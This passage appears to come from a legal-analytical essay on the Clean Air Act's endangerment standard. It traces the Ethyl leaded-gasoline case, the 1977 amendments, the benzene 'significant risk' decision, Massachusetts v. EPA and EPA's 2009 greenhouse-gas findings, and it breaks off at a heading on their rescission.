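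The manufacturers replied that paint was the main cause of lead poisoning in children, which EPA had never denied. They also cited an Ethyl scientist's study of eight children with suspected lead exposure. He measured lead-210, an isotope more common in fallout dust than in paint, in their feces. Six had raised lead levels, but none had more lead-210 than a control group, so he concluded that the children had not eaten dust. EPA objected that he had not measured the lead-210 the children took in from food and air. Wright added that six children could not represent all children.

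Wilkey thought the hypothesis defied common sense. He argued that children young enough to eat dirt do not play in heavy traffic, and that only busy streets collect much lead from exhaust. The second claim fits poorly with measurements of dust in city parks, which contained between 194 and 3,357 parts per million of lead. His stronger evidence was an internal EPA memorandum stating that none of the studies directly tied exhaust lead to harm in any human being.

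Wright did not require proof of the hypothesis, which he treated as secondary support for the evidence on inhaled lead. He thought it much better founded than the theory about swallowed asbestos fibers in *Reserve Mining*. Researchers had found lead in both the dust and the children, and animals absorbed lead from dust they ate.

### How closely judges should study the science

Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, this evidence only had to give EPA's conclusion a rational basis. Wright admitted that the court "might well have sustained" a decision not to regulate lead on health grounds.

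The Supreme Court had complicated the test in 1971 by telling judges to ask whether an agency had made a "clear error of judgment". Wright worried that courts would take this as permission to redo an agency's work. He read the phrase to mean an error so clear that the decision no longer had a rational basis. Wilkey accepted that reading and still found the rule irrational. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the majority studied the record to see whether EPA had considered the relevant factors, while the dissenters checked whether EPA had a rational basis for preferring some studies to others.

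Chief Judge Bazelon, joined by Judge McGowan, doubted that judges should be doing either. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable, because judges on each side could make simplistic arguments sound plausible. He argued that courts would do more good by insisting on procedures that exposed an agency's reasoning to scientists and the public. He criticized EPA for leaving the judges to reconstruct when each study had arrived and who could have commented on it.

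Judge Leventhal thought this came close to giving up on judicial review, and he summed up his own view as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." Congress delegates broad powers to agencies, he wrote, partly because courts will check that agencies use them rationally, and a judge can't do that without understanding the subject. Judges already learn enough science to decide patent cases.

The record partly supports each of them. Wright and Wilkey both argued at length about the diets of people in cities and suburbs without any evidence, the kind of amateur science Bazelon feared. But even with better procedure, a court would have had to read the studies to see whether EPA had a consistent reason for preferring some to others.

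### The dissenters' case

Wilkey, joined by Judges Tamm and Robb, said that the dispute over the legal standard had become a matter of semantics, and that the rule failed even on EPA's own reading of the statute. He compared the agency's reasoning to a chain from the gasoline tank to the bloodstream, and said that if one link lacked evidence, EPA had made an arbitrary jump. He wanted the agency itself to explain why it had credited some studies and rejected others, and he accused the majority of supplying the missing explanations. This was a strong objection, because Wright agreed that a court may not supply an agency's reasons. Wright answered that a court could uphold an imperfectly explained decision if it could reasonably work out how the agency had reached it.

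Wilkey also relied on criticism of EPA's early proposals by the White House science office, the Interior and Commerce Departments, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Wright answered that Interior and Commerce represented interests other than health, and that the health department had endorsed removing lead in August 1973, provided that the replacement was no more harmful. By EPA's count, independent scientists who commented favored the rule by about two to one.

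The criticism was also less damaging than Wilkey suggested. In early 1973 the health secretary had written that there was no firm evidence that lead in gasoline harmed the public. But he allowed in the same letter that this lead might add to people's total burden and leave them less able to withstand poisoning from other sources, which is close to the theory EPA adopted. The manufacturers' allies also used the disagreement within the government. Robinson (1972) told the directors of the Lead Industries Association in *Lead in Gasoline* that the association had sent the Interior Department's position paper to every member of Congress.

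The longest part of Wilkey's dissent was about procedure. EPA published its final review of the science on the same day as the rule, and it had received some of the studies of children only in October or November 1973. The agency put new studies in a public file but did not say which ones it would use. Wilkey found only one substantive critique of the draft review, from the manufacturer Nalco. Wright replied that the important studies had been in the file for months and that the late ones on children merely corroborated a hypothesis that was already reasonable. The Environmental Law Reporter argued that the manufacturers had lost little, because the new studies were no more conclusive than the old ones and invited the same objections. That is a fair answer for most of the record, but the public should have had a chance to criticize the revised Newark study.

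Judge MacKinnon took a position between the two sides. He agreed that the statute gave EPA strong precautionary powers, but he wanted "some showing of an actual danger now or in the future" and a demonstrable basis in fact for it. He objected to Wright's remark that regulators must sometimes act on a "slight or nonexistent data base". He blamed the procedural faults on the court's own order giving EPA 30 days to decide, and he would have sent the rule back for public comment with no fixed deadline. He thought EPA might well justify the rule on a second attempt. Wilkey was also open to a later rule based on better evidence.

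### What happened to people's blood

Better evidence arrived within a few years. In the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, Americans' average blood lead fell 37 percent, from 14.6 micrograms per 100 milliliters in early 1976 to 9.2 in early 1980. For people aged 1 to 74, the average was 12.8 over that entire survey and 2.8 in the next one, which covered 1988 to 1991. By then EPA had cut the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, and leaded gasoline for road vehicles became illegal in 1996.

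These figures strongly support the claim the manufacturers had fought hardest, that lead from exhaust contributed significantly to the lead in people's blood. They do not measure the effect of the 1973 health rule alone. Lead use would have fallen even if Wilkey's view had prevailed, because most new cars from 1975 on had catalytic converters, which leaded fuel would ruin, and a separate EPA rule required filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline for them. People were also taking in less lead from other sources, including the solder in food cans.

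One success also cannot show that the court's test for evidence was a good one. The judges would probably have upheld the opposite decision on the same record, so the right answer came from EPA rather than from the test. To judge the test, one would need to know how often agencies were right when they acted on evidence of this quality, and how often they were wrong when they declined to act. The lead case is famous partly because EPA was right, so it is a poor guide to either rate.

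The case is more informative about the drawbacks of waiting. Almost all the evidence either side cited was less than five years old in 1976, and researchers had produced most of it to support or oppose the rule. Much of that research might not have been done without the prospect of regulation. The most persuasive evidence, the fall in blood lead across the whole population, became available only because refiners had begun to remove lead from gasoline.

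## The 1977 wording and the limit set by the benzene case

Congress settled the argument over the words "will endanger" in August 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to let EPA act on less proof. Lawmakers had begun to re-examine the Act in 1975, as the clean-up deadlines they had set in 1970 arrived and proved unrealistic, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). The amendments also postponed the deadlines for meeting national air quality standards (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981).

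In section 401 of the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), the U.S. Congress put the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" into the provisions on vehicle exhaust, fuel additives and common air pollutants, among others. This removed the contrast between "endanger" in one provision and "adverse effect" in another, which Judge Wright's opinion in *Ethyl* had relied on. EPA could now list a common pollutant, and so start the mandatory timetable for national standards, on a reasonable expectation of danger. If Congress had earlier wanted firm proof before imposing those duties, as Wright thought, it no longer did.

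The House committee behind the bill said in its report, H.R. Rep. 95-294, that it wanted to emphasize the "preventive or precautionary nature of the act" and to make sure that regulation "can effectively prevent harm before it occurs". A committee report is not law, but the enacted wording supports the same reading, and in 2007 the Supreme Court wrote that Congress had amended the vehicle provision to approve the *Ethyl* decision.

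Two other changes relate to the *Ethyl* judges' disagreements over science and procedure. EPA now had to appoint an independent committee of seven, including a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the air quality standards and the science behind them every five years. A court could now overturn a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error. Judge Wilkey's complaint about late studies would have had to meet that test.

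### Section 202(a)(1) before and after

Section 202(a)(1) requires EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles when a pollutant meets a test. Congress rewrote the test in 1977.

| Part of the test | 1970 text | 1977 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "in his judgment" | "in his judgment" |
| How vehicles relate to the pollution | "causes or contributes to, or is likely to cause or to contribute to" | "cause, or contribute to" |
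| How dangerous the pollution must be | "endangers" | "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" |
| What the pollution must threaten | "the public health or welfare" | "public health or welfare" |

The 1970 text required only that vehicles be "likely" to contribute to the pollution, but it put the danger in the present tense. In 1977, Congress moved the allowance for uncertainty from the contribution to the danger. On a literal reading, EPA now has to find that vehicles do contribute to the pollution, but it needs only a reasonable expectation that the pollution is dangerous. The change is sensible because tailpipe emissions are easy to measure, while their effects on people may take decades to appear.

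"Anticipated" lets EPA rely on projections as well as observed harm. "Reasonably" limits this by requiring officials to explain why they fear a danger, though the statute gives no figure for how likely the danger must be.

In 1977 Congress added the words "in his judgment", which leave the decision to the Administrator, to the fuel-additive provision. It also added "contributes", which ruled out Ethyl's argument that an additive had to be dangerous by itself. The vehicle provision sets no minimum contribution. Section 111, on factories and power plants, covers only sources that contribute "significantly", which suggests that Congress would have used a similar word in the vehicle provision if it had wanted a minimum there.

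"Public health" includes the health of people unusually sensitive to pollution, such as asthmatics, according to a 1970 Senate report on the Act. The Act defines "welfare" much more broadly, covering soil, crops, wildlife, visibility, property and personal comfort, as well as weather and climate, which became important when EPA turned to greenhouse gases. Because the test is worded "health or welfare", a threat to either is enough.

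The test excludes costs, which EPA considers afterwards, when it decides how soon manufacturers must comply. Browner, Reilly and colleagues, in *Brief of Former EPA Administrators*, told the Supreme Court that the only criterion for taking the first step toward regulation is scientific. The four had run EPA under presidents of both parties, but they were arguing one side of the greenhouse-gas dispute and overstated the point. Science can estimate a risk, but deciding whether that risk is large enough to count as a danger is partly a question of policy, as Wright had recognized in *Ethyl*.

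### The air standard for lead

The main early test of the amended Act again concerned lead. A court had forced EPA to list lead as a common pollutant in 1976, and in October 1978 the agency limited it to 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over three months. A trade association and a mining company, St. Joe Minerals, sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (Wright, 1980). Judge MacKinnon, who had dissented in *Ethyl*, sat on the panel and did not dissent.

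EPA had designed the standard for children under five. It wanted 99.5 percent of them to have less than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. Children who breathe the same air end up with different amounts of lead, so the average had to be well below 30, and EPA calculated that it had to be 15. It then worked out the limit for the air:

*L* = (*T* − *N*) / *r*

*T* is the target average of 15, *N* is the 12 micrograms that EPA attributed to food and other sources, and *r* is the rise in a child's blood lead for each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air, which EPA put at 2. The limit *L* is therefore (15 − 12) / 2, or 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter.

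Because of the subtraction, the limit is sensitive to the estimate for other sources. If they had contributed 13 micrograms instead of 12, the limit would have been 1.0, and if they had contributed 10, it would have been 2.5. EPA admitted that 12 was only a theoretical national average, but the industry did not contest it.

The industry attacked the figure of 30 instead. EPA read the science as showing that anemia begins in children at about 40 micrograms and damage to the nervous system at about 50. At 30 a child has no symptoms, but lead has begun to interfere with the production of heme, which the blood needs to carry oxygen. The trade association called this a "subclinical" effect of no importance to health. It argued that Congress had authorized EPA to protect people only from clearly harmful effects.

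Wright found no such limit in the Act. Congress had required an "adequate margin of safety", which he read as covering harms that research had not yet uncovered and effects whose medical importance was disputed. EPA therefore did not need a medical consensus. He quoted the House committee's statement of purpose and concluded that Congress had directed the Administrator "to err on the side of caution". He also cited the committee's warning that past margins of safety had often turned out to be small or nonexistent once researchers learned more. The same was true of lead, and in 2008 EPA cut the limit to 0.15 micrograms, a tenth of the level that the industry had called too strict.

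St. Joe argued that EPA should have considered what the standard would cost. Wright replied that Congress had mentioned cost in other sections and left it out of this one, and that a company facing ruin should take its case to Congress. When EPA announced the standard, it had promised to study the economic effects for 18 months and to consider asking Congress to change the Act if those effects proved out of proportion to the health benefits. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not weigh costs when it sets these standards.

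*Lead Industries* is only indirect authority on the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", because EPA had listed lead under the old wording and the companies were challenging the level of the standard, which a different section governs. The judges did, however, apply the precautionary purpose of the 1977 amendments to setting the standard, a later stage of regulation than listing.

### Benzene in the workplace

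The Supreme Court set a limit on precaution that same summer, under another statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the amount of benzene allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, an industrial chemical and an ingredient of gasoline, causes leukemia at high exposures.

The benzene case involved two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Section 6(b)(5) required the Secretary of Labor to set whichever standard for a toxic material best ensured, "to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". Section 3(8) defined a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".

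OSHA's general policy for substances that cause cancer was to assume that no level of exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore asked the public whether 1 part per million was feasible, not whether 10 was dangerous.

There was little evidence of danger at 10 parts per million. One study had found three leukemia deaths among 594 Dow Chemical workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million of benzene, but they had probably also handled other chemicals that could cause cancer. OSHA expected the rule to require about $266 million in equipment and roughly $200 million in first-year operating costs to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

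In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote that before issuing a standard, OSHA had to find that the workplace was unsafe, meaning that it posed a significant risk that a change in practices could reduce. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA lost because it had relied on its policy instead of making this finding. Stevens did not say that benzene was harmless at 10 parts per million.

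No opinion had a majority. Four Justices, including Stevens, agreed that the Act required a finding of significant risk, and four dissented. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the Secretary to choose between workers' lives and industry's money. A law-review comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the result "lengthy and confusing".

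Justice Marshall's dissent is more convincing about the text. Stevens relied on the Senate's decision to narrow an early draft of section 6(b)(5), after Senator Dominick complained that it would require employers to protect workers from mosquitoes. Marshall pointed out that the draft already contained the "reasonably necessary" clause. If senators had thought this clause confined OSHA to significant risks, they would have had no reason to worry.

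Stevens was more persuasive about the consequences of OSHA's theory. A federal research institute had listed 2,415 workplace substances that might cause cancer. Under the theory, proof that one of them caused cancer at a very high dose would justify the strictest feasible limit at any dose. Without a clear mandate, Stevens would not assume that Congress had given OSHA such "unprecedented power over American industry". The Court later developed similar reasoning into the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic and political significance.

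### How large a risk is significant

Stevens gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If regularly inhaling gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Only two other Justices joined this part of his opinion, and it leaves open whether risks between those two figures, which differ by a factor of a million, are significant.

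The examples also omit units, such as whether a risk is per year or over a working life. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most a 1 in 90,000 chance of death per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years, which is close to the level that Stevens thought might be significant. The witness admitted that his estimate was only "slightly better than a guess".

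The number of people at risk matters too. If 200 million people each took one drink a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from each drink, about 73 would die every year. Marshall made the related objection that a small risk to each employee can still kill many employees, and that a rule based only on each person's odds would leave OSHA unable to prevent those deaths.

In the same part of the opinion, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. This was a milder demand than that of the lead manufacturers in *Ethyl*, who wanted proof that the harm itself was probable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death could meet Stevens's standard if OSHA showed that the chance was probably that high.

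Stevens's test can still exclude dangers that *Ethyl* would cover. Suppose scientists see a 40 percent chance that a chemical kills 1 worker in 100 and a 60 percent chance that it is harmless. The overall risk to a worker is 0.4 × 1/100, or 1 in 250, four times the level in Stevens's example. Wright, who weighed probability against severity, would count that as a serious danger. But OSHA could not act on a strict reading of Stevens's test, because the chemical is probably harmless.

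Stevens softened the test, which he said was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or show anything close to scientific certainty, and courts had to allow it some leeway "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge". It could use assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. In the example above, that might let the agency assume that the chemical is deadly.

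He also suggested a cheaper form of precaution. OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit, then tighten the limit if the results showed it was too lax.

Marshall doubted that this leeway would be enough. Leukemia can take more than 20 years to appear, and nobody had reliable records of what workers had breathed decades earlier. If judges demanded numbers, he wrote, OSHA would have to either do nothing or "deceive the public" with figures built on guesses. Meanwhile, the uncertainty would leave workers at risk. He took some comfort from Justice Powell, who had joined most of Stevens's opinion but did not think the Act required OSHA to put a number on every risk.

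Justice Marshall was certain that the decision would "not stand the test of time", but the requirement lasted, and it did not stop OSHA from regulating. Six weeks after the decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of a workplace limit on lead, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980). In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust and held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, a question it had left undecided in the benzene case.

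The test sometimes stopped OSHA from acting. In 1985 the agency declined to lower exposure limits in the cottonseed industry because it found too little evidence of a significant risk, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. The medical experts had agreed that the dust was biologically active, and all had recommended medical checks for workers.

OSHA adopted the benzene limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the leukemia risk. This showed that the agency could make the finding, but workers had waited nine years for it.

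### Whether precaution has a minimum

*Ethyl* and the benzene case both use the words "significant risk", but for opposite purposes. EPA adopted the words to describe a lower standard than the proof of harm the lead manufacturers wanted. Stevens used them to require more of OSHA, which had claimed power to regulate any risk at all. The gasoline rule would probably have passed Stevens's test, because EPA had found that lead posed a significant risk at the levels city children were then absorbing, which is the kind of finding OSHA had left out.

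The benzene decision does not bind EPA under the Clean Air Act. Stevens was interpreting the word "safe" in a definition that section 202(a)(1) does not use. Judges also review OSHA's findings for "substantial evidence", which Marshall described as more rigorous than the arbitrary-and-capricious test that EPA faces. The two statutes can produce very different limits for the same substance. The workplace limit on lead was 50 micrograms per cubic meter, 33 times the limit for outdoor air. However, the workplace limit applied to adults during working hours, while the outdoor limit had to protect small children all day.

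Stevens's concern still applies to any precautionary statute. Almost every activity carries some risk, so a trigger with no minimum level of risk would let an agency regulate almost anything. Wright had accepted this in *Ethyl* when he confined his principle to "reasonable limits", and the word "reasonably" in the 1977 text suggests a similar restriction.

It is less clear whether the minimum bars the agency from regulating risks below it or only allows the agency to ignore them. Chief Justice Burger, who joined Stevens, wrote that OSHA had authority to leave trivial risks alone, citing a Clean Air Act decision by the D.C. Circuit. That authority would still let an agency choose to regulate a trivial risk. Stevens went further and barred OSHA from regulating risks that were not significant, which allows a company to have such a rule struck down. The text of section 202(a)(1) does not specify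 which kind of minimum it contains.

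## When an agency must decide: Massachusetts v. EPA and the 2009 finding

Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate a vehicle pollutant once the Administrator finds that it contributes to dangerous air pollution. The section sets no deadline for deciding, so an agency that preferred not to regulate could try to avoid the duty by never making a finding. The dispute over greenhouse gases tested whether EPA could do this.

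### The petition and the refusal

Nineteen private organizations petitioned EPA on October 20, 1999, to limit four greenhouse gases from new vehicles: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons. EPA's general counsel had advised the year before that the agency had the power to regulate carbon dioxide. The agency waited 15 months before asking for public comment, received more than 50,000 comments, and denied the petition on September 8, 2003.

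EPA now said it had no such power. It argued that Congress had designed the Act for local pollution and had declined to pass binding limits on greenhouse gases in 1990. The Supreme Court had stopped another agency from regulating tobacco in 2000, and EPA argued that regulating greenhouse gases would have even greater economic and political effects.

EPA also said that even if it had the power, it would not use it. It accepted that human activity had greatly increased greenhouse gases and that temperatures had risen, but it relied on a statement in a 2001 National Research Council report that a causal link between the two "cannot be unequivocally established". The same report had concluded that the gases were causing temperatures to rise. EPA's other reasons were matters of policy. It preferred voluntary programs, considered vehicle standards a piecemeal approach, and feared that acting alone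 would weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries.

Massachusetts, 11 other states and several cities and environmental groups challenged the refusal in court. They lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2005, where Judge Randolph reasoned that the Administrator could weigh the same sort of policy concerns as Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four on April 2, 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

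### Who can sue over inaction

The Court first had to decide whether anyone had standing, the personal stake in the outcome that the Constitution requires of a person who sues in federal court. A plaintiff normally has to show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, trace it to the defendant, and show that winning would probably relieve it. EPA argued that nobody could meet this test because global warming harms everyone. Standing took up most of the majority opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision* (2016).

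Justice Stevens, who had also written the lead opinion in the benzene case, identified the injury as Massachusetts's loss of coastal land. The state owned a substantial part of the shoreline, and its experts said rising seas had already begun to cover it. EPA did not dispute that greenhouse gases from human activity cause warming, and American transportation produced more than 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Stevens therefore reasoned that vehicle standards could slow the warming even if emissions from China and India kept growing.

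He applied the test generously for two reasons. Congress had created a right to challenge EPA's refusal, and a plaintiff with such a right need not meet all the normal requirements about immediacy and relief. He also thought a state deserved "special solicitude", because in joining the Union it gives up its power to negotiate treaties or force its neighbors to cut emissions. In a footnote, he cited an appeals court's view that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability needed to establish standing. This is close to the rule in *Ethyl*, applied to the right to sue.

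Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, found no precedent for treating states differently. He also thought the evidence of injury was weak. One expert predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100, but the computer model of the state's coastal land had an average error of about 30 centimeters. He added that new American vehicles accounted for only a fraction of 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and that nobody had shown that limiting those emissions would save any land in Massachusetts.

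Roberts was right that the link between a vehicle standard and a particular stretch of coast was speculative. But under his approach, almost nobody could sue over a harm with many small causes. The lead manufacturers' argument for judging exhaust in isolation had a similar flaw.

An agency may act under an endangerment standard before any harm has occurred, but even after Massachusetts v. EPA, an outsider who sues to force a decision must show an actual or imminent injury. Massachusetts could point to land that it said it was already losing to the sea. Someone who feared that an AI system might one day help build a weapon would have no comparable loss. Congress could create a right to sue over a regulator's inaction, but plaintiffs would still need a concrete injury.

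### Whether the gases are air pollutants

The Act defines an air pollutant as any "air pollution agent", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. Stevens thought greenhouse gases plainly fit this definition. He acknowledged that Congress might not have foreseen global warming when it wrote the vehicle provision, but said it had used broad language so that new science would not make the Act obsolete.

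Justice Stevens distinguished the tobacco case, FDA v. Brown & Williamson, on two grounds. Classifying tobacco as a drug would have required a ban, whereas EPA would only limit emissions and would have to allow time for new technology and consider its cost. The FDA had also told Congress repeatedly that it lacked authority over tobacco, while EPA had never disclaimed authority over greenhouse gases before it refused the petition.

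Justice Scalia, in a dissent supported by the same four justices, argued that the word "including" did not make every airborne substance a pollutant. He borrowed an example from the government's brief, which noted that the phrase "any American automobile, including any truck or minivan" does not cover a foreign minivan. He wrote that the majority's reading would make everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence," an air pollutant. He would have accepted EPA's view that air pollution means dirty air near the ground.

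Scalia is right about the grammar, but greenhouse gases are still agents of air pollution if a change in the atmosphere that warms the climate counts as pollution. Congress had listed climate among the effects on "welfare" that the Act covers, which supports the majority's answer.

### The duty to decide

The statute leaves the finding to the Administrator's "judgment", and EPA had treated the word as permission to weigh policy. Stevens called it "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". The judgment had to concern whether vehicle emissions contributed to pollution that might endanger the public. EPA could answer the petition in one of three ways:

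- find that they did, and regulate them
- find that they did not, and leave them alone
- give a reasonable explanation, grounded in the statute, of why it could not or would not decide

EPA could not justify its refusal to decide by pointing to voluntary programs or foreign negotiations, because they had no bearing on whether the gases were dangerous. Stevens added that the President's authority in foreign affairs does not extend to refusing to carry out domestic laws. Scientific uncertainty could excuse EPA only if it was so profound that the agency could not form a reasoned judgment, and EPA would have to say so.

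The Court did not order EPA to find that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it left open whether the agency had to make a finding at all. It also set no deadline.

Scalia objected that the Act does not specify when an Administrator must form a judgment. He wrote that Congress knew how to impose such a duty, and cited a job-training law that gave the Secretary of Labor 120 days to decide a complaint about misspent grants. He considered the effect on foreign policy a valid reason to put off a decision. He also thought EPA had met the majority's own test, and as evidence he quoted the agency's long account of the uncertainties in climate science.

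On the text, Scalia had the stronger argument, since the duty to answer is largely the Court's inference. But under his reading, any administration could have escaped the word "shall" by listing reasons to wait. He was less persuasive about uncertainty. EPA had described many gaps in the science but had never said that they prevented a judgment. It had concluded only that regulation would not be "effective or appropriate" at that time. Under the 1977 wording, EPA has to judge only whether danger "may reasonably be anticipated", which is much easier than proving an unequivocal causal link.

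### Ten years to the first standards

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | October 20, 1999 | |
| EPA's refusal | September 8, 2003 | 3 years 11 months |
| Supreme Court ruling | April 2, 2007 | 3 years 7 months |
| Proposed findings | April 24, 2009 | 2 years 1 month |
| Final findings signed | December 7, 2009 | 7 months |
| First greenhouse-gas standards for cars | May 2010 | 5 months |

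The delay continued after the ruling. According to a timeline by EPA (2021), the agency sent a draft finding to the White House budget office on December 5, 2007, but the draft never entered interagency review. In July 2008, EPA published a notice discussing its options and took comments for 120 days. It proposed the findings three months after Barack Obama became President.

EPA then completed the formal process quickly, although it held two hearings and received more than 380,000 comments, about 370,000 of them from mass mail campaigns. The dispute over whether EPA had to decide took up most of the ten and a half years between the petition and the standards.

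The duty therefore kept EPA from avoiding the question indefinitely, but it offered little protection against a danger that develops quickly. The challenge to EPA's refusal by itself took more than three years, and winning it got the petitioners only a better-reasoned answer later. A fixed deadline for answering petitions, like the 120 days in Scalia's example, would have addressed the delay more directly.

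### How EPA built the finding

EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases Under Section 202(a)* (2009) made a separate finding for each part of the statutory test: an endangerment finding about the atmosphere and a cause-or-contribute finding about vehicles.

For the endangerment finding, EPA defined the pollution as the mix of six gases: the four in the petition, plus perfluorocarbons and sulfur hexafluoride. All six trap heat and last long enough to spread throughout the atmosphere. EPA left out black carbon, a component of soot that also warms the climate, because it stays in the air for only about a week and scientists were less sure of its total effect. Because EPA treated the gases as a group, it did not have to show that any one of them was dangerous by itself.

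Vehicles emit four of the six gases. EPA calculated that they produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and just over 23 percent of the American total. Among other countries, only China, Russia and India emitted more from all their sources combined. EPA accepted that a trivial share might not count as a contribution, but it did not set a minimum.

EPA took most of its evidence from reports by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the federal government's climate research program and the National Research Council. These reports synthesized thousands of studies and had gone through several rounds of expert review. Some commenters wanted EPA to make a new assessment of the underlying science. The agency replied that any new assessment would have to give weight to the same reports. It read newer studies mainly to see whether they changed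 the reports' conclusions, and decided that they did not.

This method avoided a weakness in the leaded gasoline record, which had allowed Judge Wilkey to accuse EPA of crediting the studies it liked and faulting the rest. The method works only for subjects that scientists have already reviewed at length. An agency facing a new hazard would have to assemble and weigh the studies itself, as EPA did with lead.

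The reports put probabilities on some of their conclusions. The IPCC considered it "very likely", which it defined as a probability of 90 to 99 percent, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Its forecasts were less certain, with estimates of further warming by the end of the century ranging from 1.1 to 6.4 degrees Celsius, depending on future emissions and how strongly the climate responded to them.

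EPA dealt with this uncertainty by giving more weight to the better-supported effects. It found strong evidence that warming would worsen ozone pollution, which harms the lungs, and that rising seas would threaten coastal areas. It gave less weight to effects on pollen and infectious diseases. It also considered benefits, such as faster growth of some crops and fewer deaths from cold. It cited a study of 50 American cities in which cold snaps raised death rates by 1.6 percent and heat waves by 5.7 percent, but acknowledged that warming's net effect on deaths was uncertain.

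EPA also weighed probability against severity, following *Ethyl*. It concluded, for example, that even a low probability of more destructive hurricanes endangered coastal communities.

Some commenters argued that the law required at least a "significant risk of harm", the words EPA had used about lead. EPA answered that the court in *Ethyl* had found a significant risk sufficient in that case but had not made it a minimum for every case. EPA set no numerical threshold and called its weighing of the effects largely qualitative. A single number would have been hard to devise for harms as different as heat deaths and flooded roads. But without a threshold, nobody could say in advance what evidence would have led EPA to the opposite conclusion.

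### Separating the danger from the remedy

Many objections concerned what would happen after the finding. EPA rejected them because it believed Congress had separated the question of whether pollution is dangerous from the question of what to do about it.

One group of commenters wanted EPA to show that vehicle standards would remove a substantial part of the danger. EPA found no such requirement in the statute's text. It also cited a footnote in *Ethyl*, where Judge Wright wrote that knowing the separate effect of lead from exhaust helped to show whether controlling additives would work, but had no practical value in deciding whether health was endangered.

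Other commenters said that EPA should consider how people would adapt, for example by building sea walls. EPA replied that a society's ability to solve a problem does not mean the problem doesn't exist. Under the commenters' approach, if two societies faced the same threat, the more capable one would be less likely to identify it as a danger. This is a good reason to leave out future government programs, but a weaker reason to leave out adjustments that people make without any policy, since those affect how much harm the pollution will do. EPA admitted that it could not fully separate the two, because some of the studies it used already assumed some adaptation.

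The test is whether *air pollution* endangers welfare, and the cost of a regulation is not an effect of pollution. Commenters argued that expensive regulation would itself harm the public's welfare, so EPA should compare that harm with the harm from warming. Their argument had some basis in the Act, which includes "effects on economic values" in its definition of welfare. EPA compared the objection to confusing whether a patient is ill with whether the cure is worse than the illness.

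EPA also issued the 2009 findings alone, although it had usually proposed a finding together with the standards based on it. The findings imposed no requirements on industry, as EPA's *Climate Change* explains, but EPA needed them before it could set vehicle standards. The first standards covered cars and light trucks of model years 2012 to 2016. EPA had proposed an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon if manufacturers met it through fuel economy alone.

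The separation stops an agency from denying a danger because the remedy is expensive. It works less well when the remedy follows automatically. Commenters warned that vehicle standards would also trigger permit requirements for factories and power plants, and some urged EPA to find no endangerment for that reason. An official who is not allowed to weigh such consequences openly has a motive to let them influence the scientific judgment.

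### The challenge to the finding

States and industry groups challenged the finding, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on June 26, 2012, in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (2012). The judges concluded that EPA had a substantial scientific record and had not acted arbitrarily or capriciously.

They also held that EPA did not have to establish a minimum threshold of risk or harm before finding endangerment. EPA therefore does not have to make a separate finding of significant risk under the vehicle provision, as OSHA had to do under the benzene decision. EPA still could not regulate a trivial risk at will, because it would have to give a court a rational basis for calling that risk a danger.

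The court also excluded cost from the threshold question. The challengers could still raise the expense of regulation when EPA set the standards, or take it to Congress. They had also contested two rules that phased in the permit requirements for factories and power plants and limited them to the largest sources. According to Justia's *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. EPA* (2012), the judges dismissed those claims because no challenger had standing. The rules had reduced the burden on industry, so the companies could not show any injury from them.

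## How the greenhouse-gas finding was rescinded

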